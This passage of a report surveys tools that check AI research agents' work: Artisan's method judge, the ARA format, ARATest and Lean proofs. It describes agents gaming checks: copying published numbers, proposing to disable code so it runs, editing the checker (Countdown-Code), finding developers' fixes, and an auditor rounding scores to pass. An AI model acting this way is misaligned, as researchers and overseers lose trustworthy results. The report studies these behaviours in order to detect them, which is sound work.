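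The agent can use this feedback to look for its mistake. With the uncorrected p-values, the feedback showed that Artisan's first numbers didn't match, and Artisan added the correction that the paper describes. But an agent could also use the feedback to keep adjusting its script until the numbers agreed, and the resulting script might hide an error in the paper.

### Copied results, last-mile reproductions and full reproductions

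A matching table doesn't show how much of the experiment the script repeated. Artisan therefore has a method judge, a language model that reads each script whose output matches and puts it in one of three categories:

- **Copied result:** the script takes the numbers from a stored file or from the paper. For a table about Unimocg, a tool that works out which parts of a program call each other, a one-line script printed a summary file that came with the artifact.
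- **Last-mile reproduction:** the script starts from saved raw data and repeats only the later steps. One paper's full experiment would have taken hundreds of hours, so the script processed the authors' raw data instead.
- **Full reproduction:** the script repeats as much of the experiment as possible. For another table in the same paper, it ran the authors' program on an example, generated the raw data and analyzed it.

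Artisan accepts last-mile and full reproductions. If the judge finds a copied result, the agent has to try another method.

A last-mile reproduction, like an economics package that starts from cleaned data, can't reveal problems in the steps it skips, so it wouldn't show that a research agent had invented the raw data. An artifact standard should therefore require a record of which kind of reproduction supports each claim, along with the logs of any run that the script skips.

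### How Artisan performed

With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, Artisan reproduced 44 of the 60 tables, 24 of them in full and 20 from raw data. Each attempt cost an average of $0.45 in model fees and took 48 minutes, including the time to run the experiments. With a cheaper model from DeepSeek, it reproduced 19 tables at $0.05 per attempt.

The general coding agent on which Baek and Pradel built Artisan reproduced 14 tables with GPT-5.1. It had neither the table with hidden digits nor the judges' feedback, so the gap reflects the whole design. To see what each part contributed, they also removed one at a time:

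| Version | Tables with matching numbers | Copied | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Artisan | 46 | 2 | 44 |
| Without the method judge | 48 | 21 | 27 |
| Without the output judge | 28 | 1 | 27 |
| Without the formatting tool | 44 | 9 | 35 |

Artisan matched 48 tables without the method judge and 46 with it, but 21 of the 48 were copies. Comparing only the numbers would therefore have wrongly favored the version without the judge. The agent could often do the work, since it reproduced 17 more tables when the judge rejected copies.

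The formatting tool is a language model that arranges a script's output to match the table's layout. Without it, copied results rose from two to nine, apparently because copying the finished table was an easy way to get the layout right. An artifact standard could make such copying less likely by accepting results in any clear format.

There were ten tables that none of the agents tested could reproduce. For five of these, the artifact contained stored results that its own code no longer produced. The agents kept trying to match the stored numbers until they reached the limit of 30 steps.

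Artisan's scripts also helped Baek and Pradel find the 20 errors mentioned earlier, which affected 13 of the 23 papers. In nine cases, the public code or data differed from the version used for the paper. Five were transcription errors, such as 1.15 in a paper where the artifact gave 0.15. Four were rounding errors, and two were errors in the artifact itself.

The papers' authors confirmed 14 of the 16 errors that did not involve rounding. Five of the 14 are in papers that Pradel co-wrote, so those confirmations are less independent. A person had to decide in each case whether the paper, the artifact or Artisan's script was wrong.

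### Where the copied numbers came from

Baek and Pradel examined 30 copied-results scripts from their experiments. The numbers came from:

- result files in the artifact (12 scripts)
- the text of the paper's PDF (seven)
- saved output in the authors' notebooks (seven)
- hints in the text around the hidden table (three)
- a copy of the paper that the agent found online (one)

Deleting stored results before the run would have stopped at most 19 of these scripts. The other 11 relied on the paper, which can't be withheld because an agent has to read it to know what to reproduce.

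The method judge can catch copies from any source. Baek and Pradel tested it on these 30 scripts and on 60 genuine ones they had written. It caught 27 of the 30 copies and wrongly rejected two genuine scripts. It was worse at judging how complete a reproduction was, and mislabeled 11 of 30 last-mile scripts as full.

One of the false alarms arose because the judge can read a script but not run it. The script ended by printing a results file that it had just generated, and the judge treated the file as part of the original artifact. Deleting the file and running the script would have settled the question, so checks work best when they combine reading and running.

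Agents take similar shortcuts elsewhere. Ding and colleagues describe agents that report numbers copied from the paper they were supposed to reproduce. While developing the security toolkit in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, researchers saw an agent propose disabling every line of a program so that it would run without errors.

By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open research questions began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. This may be partly because they had no published number to match.

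### When passing the check earns a reward

Checks like these can also shape how future agents behave. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the code passes tests.

Researchers disagree about how safe it is to rely on automatic checks. A model can cheat without tricking the compiler if the test requires too little. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a review that presents automatic checks as effectively eliminating cheating, since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

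Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, demonstrated this with a puzzle about trains. The model is given several trains, some labeled as eastbound, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A simple checker tests only whether the answer labels every train correctly, so it also accepts a list of statements like "train 0 goes east," which contains no rule. A stricter checker renames the trains before testing the answer, so a real rule still works but the list fails.

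The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. With the simple checker, the model increasingly gave answers that passed only that checker. With the stricter checker, the share of such answers stayed near zero. Since the two training runs differed only in the checker, the simple checker must have caused the shortcuts. However, the puzzle is far simpler than research.

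An evaluator can apply the same idea to an artifact by changing something the result should depend on, such as the random seed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses several such protections. For some tasks, it generates new inputs at grading time and measures correctness and speed on different inputs, so stored answers don't help. It also runs the agent's code under a restricted account that can't read the expected answers or change the score.

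Cheating can also spread through training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle, combining numbers to reach a target, and let them edit the file that checked their answers. Before reinforcement learning, most of the models were trained on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating.

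After reinforcement learning, some of these models cheated more than 96% of the time. Without the examples, only two of the eight models learned to cheat. One model with 8 billion parameters did not cheat even after training on the examples. If developers train new agents on work that has passed an artifact standard, a few undetected copies in that work could have a similar effect.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the problem in more realistic software tasks. The model earned a reward when its bug fixes passed the tests, but it sometimes searched for the original developers' fix instead of working one out. The team added a monitor that reviewed each run's commands, web access and edits, and reduced the reward for runs that took shortcuts.

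Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model solved without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share it passed using a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone judging by the tests alone would have preferred the model that cheated more, just as they would have preferred the version of Artisan without its method judge.

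The monitor that penalized shortcuts also counted them for these figures, so a result obtained through a shortcut it didn't detect would count as honest. The team tried to prevent this by regularly reviewing new runs and adding any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) audits the submitted artifact instead of the agent's working record, citing evidence that training can teach models to hide their cheating. The audit can overrule the automatic check. An artifact standard would need to require audits of both the artifact and the record, because the artifact alone can't show whether the agent picked the best of 20 runs.

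### Rewarding the method

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) based part of their agent's reward on its method. The agent, Faraday, gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to recreate the figure with its own experiment.

An AI judge then has ten minutes to inspect the code, and can rerun it. It scores five things from 0 to 1 and averages them:

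- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

A copied figure with full marks for resemblance and none for anything else would score only 0.2.

By this judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from scientific fields not in its training. One training task came from a paper about a game-playing agent, and the missing figure showed whether skills learned during exploration carried over to new tasks. Claude's best attempt started with a hand-written library that already included the skills needed. Faraday ran the learning phase and tested what the agent had learned.

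Falck and colleagues chose such examples from the cases where Faraday's lead was largest. On average, Faraday scored about the same as Claude for integrity and for implementing the paper's method. Faraday also trained on this judge's scores, so it may have learned the judge's preferences as well as how to do better science. In a study of 41 Faraday attempts that the judge had rated well above the competition, human experts preferred 29 to both rivals' attempts.

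Experts don't agree much about what makes a good replication. Falck and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The judge's agreement with human experts was 0.19, and two experts' agreement with each other was 0.30. The researchers had chosen the tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. A reward for good method still depends on a standard that experts apply quite differently.

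### ArtifactCopilot and the security toolkit

Artisan checks one table at a time. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ArtifactCopilot, which examines a whole artifact and recommends a badge.

The researchers first wrote more detailed criteria, because ACM's definitions leave a lot to individual judgment. When two of them applied an early version to 24 artifacts, they agreed on the final badge for only 54%. Under the finished criteria, an evaluator may make small repairs such as installing a library or correcting a path, but an artifact can't earn the "functional" badge if the evaluator has to change the algorithm or the way it processes its main data. Stored results don't count as evidence that an artifact works, so the evaluator has to run something.

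Over three runs on 60 artifacts, ArtifactCopilot chose the badge that people had settled on in 70.56% of cases on average. It was cautious about judging artifacts functional. When it did so, it was right 98.55% of the time, but it missed about ten of the 34 functional artifacts in a typical run. It often tried one documented way of running the code, hit a technical problem and gave a low score without trying another.

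A cautious evaluator suits an artifact standard if agents can fix rejected artifacts and resubmit them. But ArtifactCopilot gave the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts, so an agent might also get a rejected artifact approved by resubmitting it unchanged. This does little harm as long as false approvals stay rare.

Wu and colleagues set the reference badges themselves, using the same criteria as ArtifactCopilot. The 70.56% therefore measures how well ArtifactCopilot applies those criteria, and a conference committee might agree with its badges less often. Other agents also did better when given the criteria. For example, OpenAI's Codex matched the reference badge 39% of the time with only ACM's policy, and 68% of the time with those criteria and ArtifactCopilot's step-by-step instructions.

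The security toolkit's accuracy was similar, at 72.22%, but on the much easier task of predicting whether an artifact will run. Of the 126 artifacts in the test, 93 did not run, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 73.81%. The toolkit identified only nine of the 33 artifacts that ran, and wrongly predicted that 11 others would run.

It also has a screening stage that reads the paper and instructions to reject artifacts that seem unlikely to run before anyone tries them. In a test on 130 artifacts, this stage rejected only six, and three of those did run. The toolkit relies on small language models that are several generations old, and its test system lacked a graphical desktop and some special hardware. Current models would probably do better, but these results don't support using the toolkit to reject papers.

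### Machine costs and human hours

The fees for automated checks are low. ArtifactCopilot costs about $0.13 per run, and Artisan's attempts at all 60 tables cost about $27. *FactReview* (2026), a system that runs experiments to check a paper's claims, costs an average of $14.40 per paper, including $3.20 for the language model. At the $20 hourly wage assumed earlier, an eight-hour human review would cost $160. But Artisan's fees don't include computing time, and Baek and Pradel excluded experiments that need graphics processors, which made up most of the cost in RECLAIM.

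Automated checks also take human work to develop and test. Baek's manual attempts took up to eight hours per paper. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 for each of 117 rankings, at least £17,550 in total. Other researchers spent more than eight person-years on the dataset used to test the security toolkit. Evaluators can reuse the checks on many papers, but they need new tests when the models or artifacts change.

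Estimates of the time saved are still rough. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), about experiments on a shared research network, reports that AI assistance cut human effort by a factor of four to six, for about $34 in fees. The researchers compared their AI-assisted hours with their own recollections of similar work, and they caution that this isn't a measured speedup.

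Wu and colleagues asked eight researchers to evaluate artifacts with and without ArtifactCopilot's reports. The researchers' average confidence was 4.06 out of 5 with a report and 3.63 without one. Wu and colleagues didn't say whether the reports saved time. The researchers agreed with the report in 15 of 16 cases, which could mean that the reports were right or that the researchers trusted them too readily.

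People still have to decide whether an output supports a claim. Most disagreements between automated evaluators and the reference badges were about this or about whether others could reuse an artifact. Wu and colleagues therefore present ArtifactCopilot as an assistant to reviewers, and the security toolkit also leaves the final badge decision to experts.

A person also has to decide how complete a reproduction needs to be. If the full experiment takes hundreds of hours, a last-mile reproduction may be enough for a minor result, but a paper's central claim may justify rerunning the whole experiment.

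## Agent-native research artifacts: writing claims as tests

Deciding whether an output supports a claim is hard partly because authors write claims in prose and leave readers to work out what would refute them. A research agent could instead record each claim in a form that a program can check, next to the code and data behind it. One group has proposed replacing papers with packages organized this way, and one of its members has since helped build a tool that tests the claims in these packages.

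### A package with four layers

In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (April 2026), Liu, Pei and colleagues describe a format they call the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA). They argue that papers leave out failed attempts and much of the detail people need to repeat the work. Using a language model, they compared the text of 23 machine learning papers with 8,921 reproduction requirements that experts had written for PaperBench. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements.

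An ARA is a folder with a short index file and four layers:

- **Logic:** the claims, what would disprove each one, and the experiments planned to test it.
- **Source:** the code, settings, software versions, hardware and random seeds.
- **Trace:** a branching history of the project's questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends.
- **Evidence:** the result tables and logs.

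The experiment plans in the logic layer give the expected direction of a result, and only the evidence layer contains the numbers. An evaluator can therefore withhold the evidence layer from an agent that reruns the work, much as Artisan hides the digits in a table.

An entry for a dead end gives the original idea, how it failed and the lesson. Liu and colleagues kept an ARA for their own paper, and one of its dead ends concerns the format. They cut the amount of code in the packages, expecting agents to find information about failures more easily. Accuracy on questions about failures stayed at 57.5%, and the recorded lesson is that even 200 extra lines elsewhere in a package can make failures harder to find.

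Researchers don't have to write these files themselves. At the end of each working session, their coding agent follows a set of instructions called the Live Research Manager. It picks out the important events from the conversation, outputs and code changes, and files them in the right layer. Each entry has a tag showing whether a person said it, the AI suggested it, the AI did it, or a person revised it. An AI suggestion keeps its tag until the researcher confirms it, so a research agent working alone would have nobody to confirm its suggestions.

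A second set of instructions, the ARA Compiler, converts existing papers and code into the format, but it can't restore details the authors never recorded.

### Better answers, partly from better sources

The first experiment tested how well agents could answer questions about research. One agent had an ARA, and the other had the paper and, where available, its code. The 450 questions covered the 23 papers and seven RE-Bench tasks, which are open-ended machine learning engineering problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

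| Type of question | Questions | With ARA | With paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the paper (PaperBench) | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| Facts stated in the paper (RE-Bench) | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% |
| Settings and other details | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% |

The overall gap of 21 points doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because the ARAs came from richer sources. For PaperBench, the compiler also had the experts' grading criteria, which contain details missing from the papers. For RE-Bench, it had logs of earlier agents' failures, and the "paper" was a language model's summary of the official solution. The first row is the fairest comparison, with a gap of 7 points.

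Another team's results also suggest that structure matters less than content. *Do Agents Need a New Kind of Paper?* (2026) describes a format that breaks papers into linked problems, methods and findings, using only what the papers contain. On a five-point scale, answers based on this format scored 2.34, compared with 2.42 for the full text and 1.96 for retrieved passages. The full text may have had an advantage because the reference answers came from it. The structured version's main advantage was that it used 95% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the full text in tasks that drew on several papers.

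### Reproducing the papers

In the second experiment, agents attempted 150 reproduction tasks from 15 of the papers. The difficulty-weighted average score was 64.4% with an ARA and 57.4% with the paper and code. On the paper with the largest gain, the agent with the ARA rewrote the code for a different software library and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled with the original library and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out.

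Two problems weaken this result. The grading used 1,743 requirements of the kind found in PaperBench's criteria, and the ARAs had been compiled with those criteria available. The reported numbers are also inconsistent with the appendix, where the 15 pairs of scores average 61.6% and 56.0%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of 7. The paper reports a p-value of 0.028 for the difference, but the same test on the listed scores gives about 0.1.

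According to the text, the ARA lost on only two papers and tied on five, but the table shows it behind on five. One of these, labeled "ftrl", appears in the text as a 6.1-point win for the ARA, while in the table the ARA loses 38.8% to 33.0%.

The project's ARA also contains a note, written after the format lost on one paper, to move some settings to a different file and rerun the test. The published table still has the original losing score for that paper. But the note shows that the developers were adjusting packages while they evaluated them, and a conventional paper would probably have left out that detail.

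### When a record of failures holds an agent back

The third experiment tested whether a record of past failures helps agents improve on existing work. On five RE-Bench tasks, one agent had an ARA and another had a paper-style summary. Both had the official solution's code, up to eight hours and $50 of model credits. The agent with the ARA made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three.

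In one of those three, the agents had to repair a language model whose word table had been scrambled. The ARA included a warning against trying to recover the original row order. The agent without the ARA tried this after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried again more than five hours later.

Another win is more doubtful. The agents had to build a system that solves 165 programming problems by prompting GPT-3.5, a much older model. Following a recommendation in the ARA, one agent began supplying hand-written solutions within ten minutes. It had solved 78 problems after four and a half hours. The other agent found the same trick after more than six hours and reached 68. Stored answers bypass GPT-3.5, so the ARA arguably helped its agent find a shortcut faster.

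Agents with the ARA fell behind on the other two tasks. In one, the agents had to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. The agent with the ARA stuck to the recommended design, while the other realized that the input numbers were small enough to store in a quarter of the space, an idea missing from the ARA. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the ARA came out ahead on both tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a recorded list of strategies helps a weaker model but can limit a stronger one. That would be a concern as research agents improve, but each condition was run only once.

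The project's log also includes a sixth task, on which the ARA lost an earlier trial by 0.806 to 0.644. The final experiment excludes it because, according to the paper, the available failure logs were too thin. In workshop slides, ARA Labs (2026) nevertheless states that "ARA wins on all three layers", above the figure of three wins in five for final scores.

### From a claim to a test

A claim still needs checking even when all its evidence is in one folder. Liu and colleagues tested an AI auditor on 23 ARAs, each with five planted errors, and it found 95 of the 115. It caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment. But in 17 of the 23 ARAs, it rounded its average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. They conclude that language models should list problems and leave the overall verdict to a fixed calculation.

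ARATest, the tool presented in *From Prose to Properties* in October 2026, takes this approach to individual claims. A language model may help to translate a claim into a test, but ordinary code computes the verdict. The translation, which the developers call a declaration, fixes three things:

- P, which cases count
- O, which quantities to compare
- Q, what relation must hold between them

The test is then: for every case x that satisfies P(x), the relation Q(x, O(x)) must hold.

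A case has to match what the claim is about. The earlier claim that method A beats method B by 3 points over five seeds is disproved if the average gap is below 2 points, so the five seeds together make one case. If each seed were its own case, the seed with a gap of 1.2 would refute the claim, even though the average gap is 3.0.

For each case, the relation can be true, false or undecided. ARATest treats a comparison as undecided if a value is approximate or the difference is too small for the number of decimals shown. When a claim covers every case, the verdict is:

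- **violated** if the relation is false for at least one case
- **inconclusive** if it is false for none but undecided for at least one
- **holds** if it is true for all of them

A claim that requires at least k of n cases to be true holds if k or more are true, is violated if too many are false for k to be reached, and is otherwise inconclusive. For example, if a method must win on at least three of five datasets and has two wins, two losses and one undecided result, the verdict is inconclusive. If a result is missing rather than undecided, there is no verdict.

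### Four datasets and an excluded fifth

The developers' main example comes from a paper about predicting how well image-recognition models will do on unfamiliar images. One predictor is top-1 accuracy, the share of familiar images that a model labels correctly. The other is LCA distance, which measures how serious a model's mistakes are, so mistaking a wolf for a dog gives a smaller distance than mistaking it for a bus.

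The paper claims that LCA distance is the better predictor on four named datasets. The table shows how strongly each predictor correlates with accuracy on the unfamiliar images, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Dataset | LCA distance | Top-1 accuracy | LCA stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | 0.903 | 0.275 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | Yes |
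| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 (excluded) | 0.582 | 0.980 | No |

In the declaration, P includes the first four datasets, O selects the two correlations, and Q requires the first correlation to be larger than the second. It is larger in all four datasets, so the claim holds. If the two correlations for ObjectNet had been equal, the verdict would have been inconclusive.

The declaration also lists ImageNet-v2 as a check outside the claim's scope. The relation fails there, and ARATest reports a "documented boundary" because the claim names the datasets it covers. If the paper had claimed that LCA distance was better on unfamiliar images in general, the same result would have counted as an overclaim.

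### Why most claims had no test

The developers tried ARATest on all 243 claims in 33 existing ARAs. An AI agent wrote the declarations, and a second AI checked whether each one preserved the meaning of its claim. Only 54 claims (22%) had a faithful declaration that ARATest could connect to the evidence. Of the 40 that ARATest decided, 32 held and eight were violated.

Two of the eight violations exposed errors in published papers. One paper says its method trains 8.4 times faster than an older one. The training times in its table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, which gives a factor of 8.66, and rounding can't explain the difference. The other paper reports gains of 3.14 and 0.97 points, while its table gives 2.44 and 0.91. Both papers' authors confirmed the errors, which are small mistakes in the text and don't overturn either paper's main finding.

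Two more violations were minor mismatches in the source material. The remaining four came from errors in the ARAs themselves, such as two column headings the compiler had swapped or a qualification it had dropped from a claim. Half of the violations were therefore false alarms about the original research, and someone had to check the sources to identify them.

The other 14 claims were inconclusive, seven of them because the reported numbers were rounded too much. For example, 79.1 minus 57.3 is 21.8, but rounding can shift each number by up to 0.05, so the true difference could be from 21.7 to 21.9.

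ARATest could not run a complete test for 189 claims. Of these, 123 need a different kind of check. They include theorems, explanations of why a method works and other qualitative claims. Another 49 were too unclear to translate, 16 lacked usable evidence, and one needed an experiment that nobody had run. The developers designed the tool's test types using these same claims, so it may cover a smaller share of the claims in new papers.

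The 49 unclear claims would be the easiest to fix under an artifact standard, because the agent could rewrite them before submission. The 123 claims would still need some other form of review.

### Planted faults and fresh experiments

To measure accuracy, the developers planted 553 faults in the result tables of two papers. Each fault changed a number so that a comparison the claim depended on became false. ARATest and two LLM judges received the same evidence and the same precise statement of the claim. ARATest found all 553 faults, one judge found 342, and the other, which had access to a calculator, found 319. None raised a false alarm on 19 correct examples.

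ARATest's perfect score is not very surprising, since the planted faults broke exactly the comparisons it was set up to calculate. The judges were right more often than they were given credit for, because they also had to identify a comparison affected by the planted fault. The first judge often rejected the claim because of a different, genuine failure. It reached the right verdict in 458 of 504 tests. The judge with the calculator did so in only 385, partly because some of its attempts exceeded an input limit.

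Speed and consistency are stronger arguments for fixed code. ARATest took under two seconds per test, while the judges took 15 to 17. When the first judge repeated each test five times, it gave the same verdict every time on only 396 of the 504 tests.

These tests use numbers that have already been reported. If an agent invented a whole table, ARATest would confirm any claim that matched it. An artifact standard would therefore still need the rerun and a way to trace numbers to their source, like the checker for the 135 agent papers.

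ARATest can also send an agent to run new experiments with the released code. In six such tests on two papers, four claims held and two were inconclusive. One test showed that a paper gives a different setting from the one in its code, and that the difference affects the results. The system worked less well in a later trial that agents ran from start to finish. Only seven of the 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports. In three of the four batches that supported a claim about one method, the agent had reused an old seed or data order, so those repeats couldn't have shown whether the original result depended on a lucky seed.

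### Logging claims as they appear

An alternative is to track claims from the moment an agent makes them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that gives every draft, experiment, table and claim its own identifier. Ordinary agent logs list model calls and commands, so a reviewer may have to search hundreds of entries to find the source of one sentence.

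Suppose an agent writes that its method reaches 87.4% accuracy, but the experiment produced 84.7%. The log would develop as follows:

1. The agent saves a draft, which gets an identifier.
2. A program extracts the sentence as a claim and links it to the exact cell in the results table.
3. A checker compares the two numbers and records a mismatch, along with the checker's version.
4. The agent corrects the sentence, which creates a new claim. The old claim and the failed check stay in the log.

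A reviewer could then list every claim in the final paper that lacks evidence or failed a check. The log also keeps rejected candidates, so a reader could see that a result was the best of 20 runs. The log records events as they happen and could supply the material for an ARA, which is the package at the end of a project.

Yin and colleagues say that systems should, at a minimum, give research objects identifiers, record how each object came from earlier ones, attach every score to the object being scored, link claims to evidence, and keep human interventions and rejected candidates in the log. They also recommend protection against tampering. One method is to include in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later deletions can be detected. This method would not reveal a run that the agent never logged, so the software that launches the experiments should write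 the entries.

They present no experiments and leave open how much to log. Recording every temporary file would bury the useful entries, but an agent that chooses what to record could leave out the awkward ones. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It had AI auditors look for errors in 50 claims from each of three research systems. The auditors were more accurate with its own system's structured records than with those of the other two. But the claims differed between systems, so some of the errors may have been easier to find.

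### When the agent writes its own test

ARATest's developers want the research agent to write the declaration when it states the claim, because it has the most information about the experiment then. But the agent also has the strongest incentive to make the test easy. It could see the five correlations, notice the failure on ImageNet-v2, and limit its claim to the other four datasets. ARATest would report that the claim holds, whether or not there was a good reason to exclude ImageNet-v2. There may be one in this case, since ImageNet-v2 was built to closely resemble the original ImageNet.

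The agent also chooses which excluded cases to list. If it left ImageNet-v2 out of the declaration, the report wouldn't show a boundary. EuroSys authors similarly choose which claims to list in their appendix.

A declaration can change the claim it is meant to test, even when the agent has no stake in that claim. In a version of the experiment with fewer types of test, the agent wrote 24 declarations for other people's claims. The reviewer withdrew five because they changed the claim, in one case by replacing a specific ratio with "greater than". Both the agent and the reviewer were AI systems, and no person checked the declarations. Nobody has yet measured how often agents weaken tests of their own claims.

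A written declaration is still easier to check than prose, because a reviewer can see in a few lines which datasets and comparisons the agent chose. An artifact standard could require the agent to submit the declaration before running the experiments and have someone else compare it with the claim. The standard could also require the tool to check every row of the results table and report those outside the claim's scope. For the ImageNet claim, this would reveal the fifth dataset even if the agent had not listed it.

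### Effort and independence

People still have to read and correct the files that the Live Research Manager writes, so the developers' description of it as adding no documentation work may be true only of the writing. After about six weeks, the ARA for their own paper had 38 session logs and 94 observations that nobody had yet turned into formal entries. The compiler's automatic check had also missed the swapped column headings, because it tests only whether a package is well formed, not whether its headings are right. The burden is lightest for a research agent that records its work from the start, since there is no finished paper to convert.

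Most of the evidence for these tools comes from the people who built them. Jiachen Liu, the lead author of the ARA paper, also co-wrote the ARATest paper, whose first author is Yifeng He. The two have also developed a language for recording claims and objections to them. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents this language as another way to use ARAs.

Others have started to adopt the idea. A special issue of the journal *Decision Sciences* requires an ARA with each submission, and *XScientist* (2026) describes a research system that exports its runs, including failed branches, as an "Agent-Native Research Artifact". But the XScientist package begins with different files from the ones Liu and colleagues specify, so a tool built for one version may not read the other. An independent test of the format would give both agents the same information, one as an ARA and the other as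 ordinary text, and have outsiders choose the papers and grade the results.

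## Machine-checked proofs and alignment research: what running the evidence can settle

ARATest could not fully test 189 of the 243 claims, and some of those were theorems, which don't depend on a table of results. But an agent can write a theorem's proof as code that a computer checks, which is stronger evidence for the theorem than any experiment. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is harder to check because some of its claims are judgments about future systems that nobody can run yet. Other alignment claims are scores that anyone with the code can recompute.

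### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert can fill in. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof instead breaks every line into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one.

Lean treats a statement as a description of what would count as a proof, and a proof as an object that fits the description. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If an agent proves "if A, then C" by chaining a function from A to B with another from B to C, Lean only has to confirm that the first function's output is what the second takes as input. If the first proves B only for positive numbers and the second requires it for all numbers, Lean rejects the chain.

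A small program called the kernel makes these comparisons. Agents usually build proofs with commands that search for steps or simplify formulas, and those commands can have bugs. But the kernel checks the finished proof, so a bug in a command should lead it to reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem. Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and a few basic axioms. Programmers have written independent checkers, so an evaluator who doubts the kernel can check the proof again with one of those.

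The check involves no random seeds or tolerances, and it should give the same result on any computer with enough memory. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one, because the kernel follows steps already found.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. This selection doesn't weaken the evidence, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. Publishing only the best of 20 training runs, by contrast, can make it look like there was a gain when there wasn't.

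### Local smoothing, proved and formalized in two days

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Under the conjecture, a wave can be extremely focused only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing.

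OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Both are on GitHub, so anyone can download the Lean files and run the check.

Until recently, requiring a formal proof would have been unreasonable for most research, because writing one was slow and took a lot of expertise. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing about 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

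Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument to check it. OpenAI released prose solutions to ten research problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such specialized areas is hard to establish without expert review.

Many results still come without a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that all ten results OpenAI published on August 1 had one. Of the 372 results released on October 6, 42% (about 156) had a complete Lean proof according to Leech and colleagues, and about a third did according to Quanta Magazine. A rule that accepted only Lean proofs would leave at least 216 of these results unsupported until they were formalized. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

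A successful check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the October 26 announcement that included local smoothing, calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. Henry Yuen had worked for years on how fast the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows. After OpenAI's model settled the question, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but that he would need time to digest it.

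### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof fits the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement means the same as the prose. Take the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, and his argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. A formal version followed in November 2026. In Lean, the statement could look like this:

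```
theorem three_primes (n : ℕ) (h1 : Odd n) (h2 : n > 5) :
  ∃ p q r : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime ∧ p + q + r = n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and". Suppose an agent leaves out `r.Prime ∧`. The proof then takes one line, choosing p = 2, q = 2 and r = n − 4. For n = 99, this gives 2 + 2 + 95. Since 95 is 5 × 19, it isn't prime, but the shortened statement doesn't require it to be. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the statement it proves is much weaker than Helfgott's theorem.

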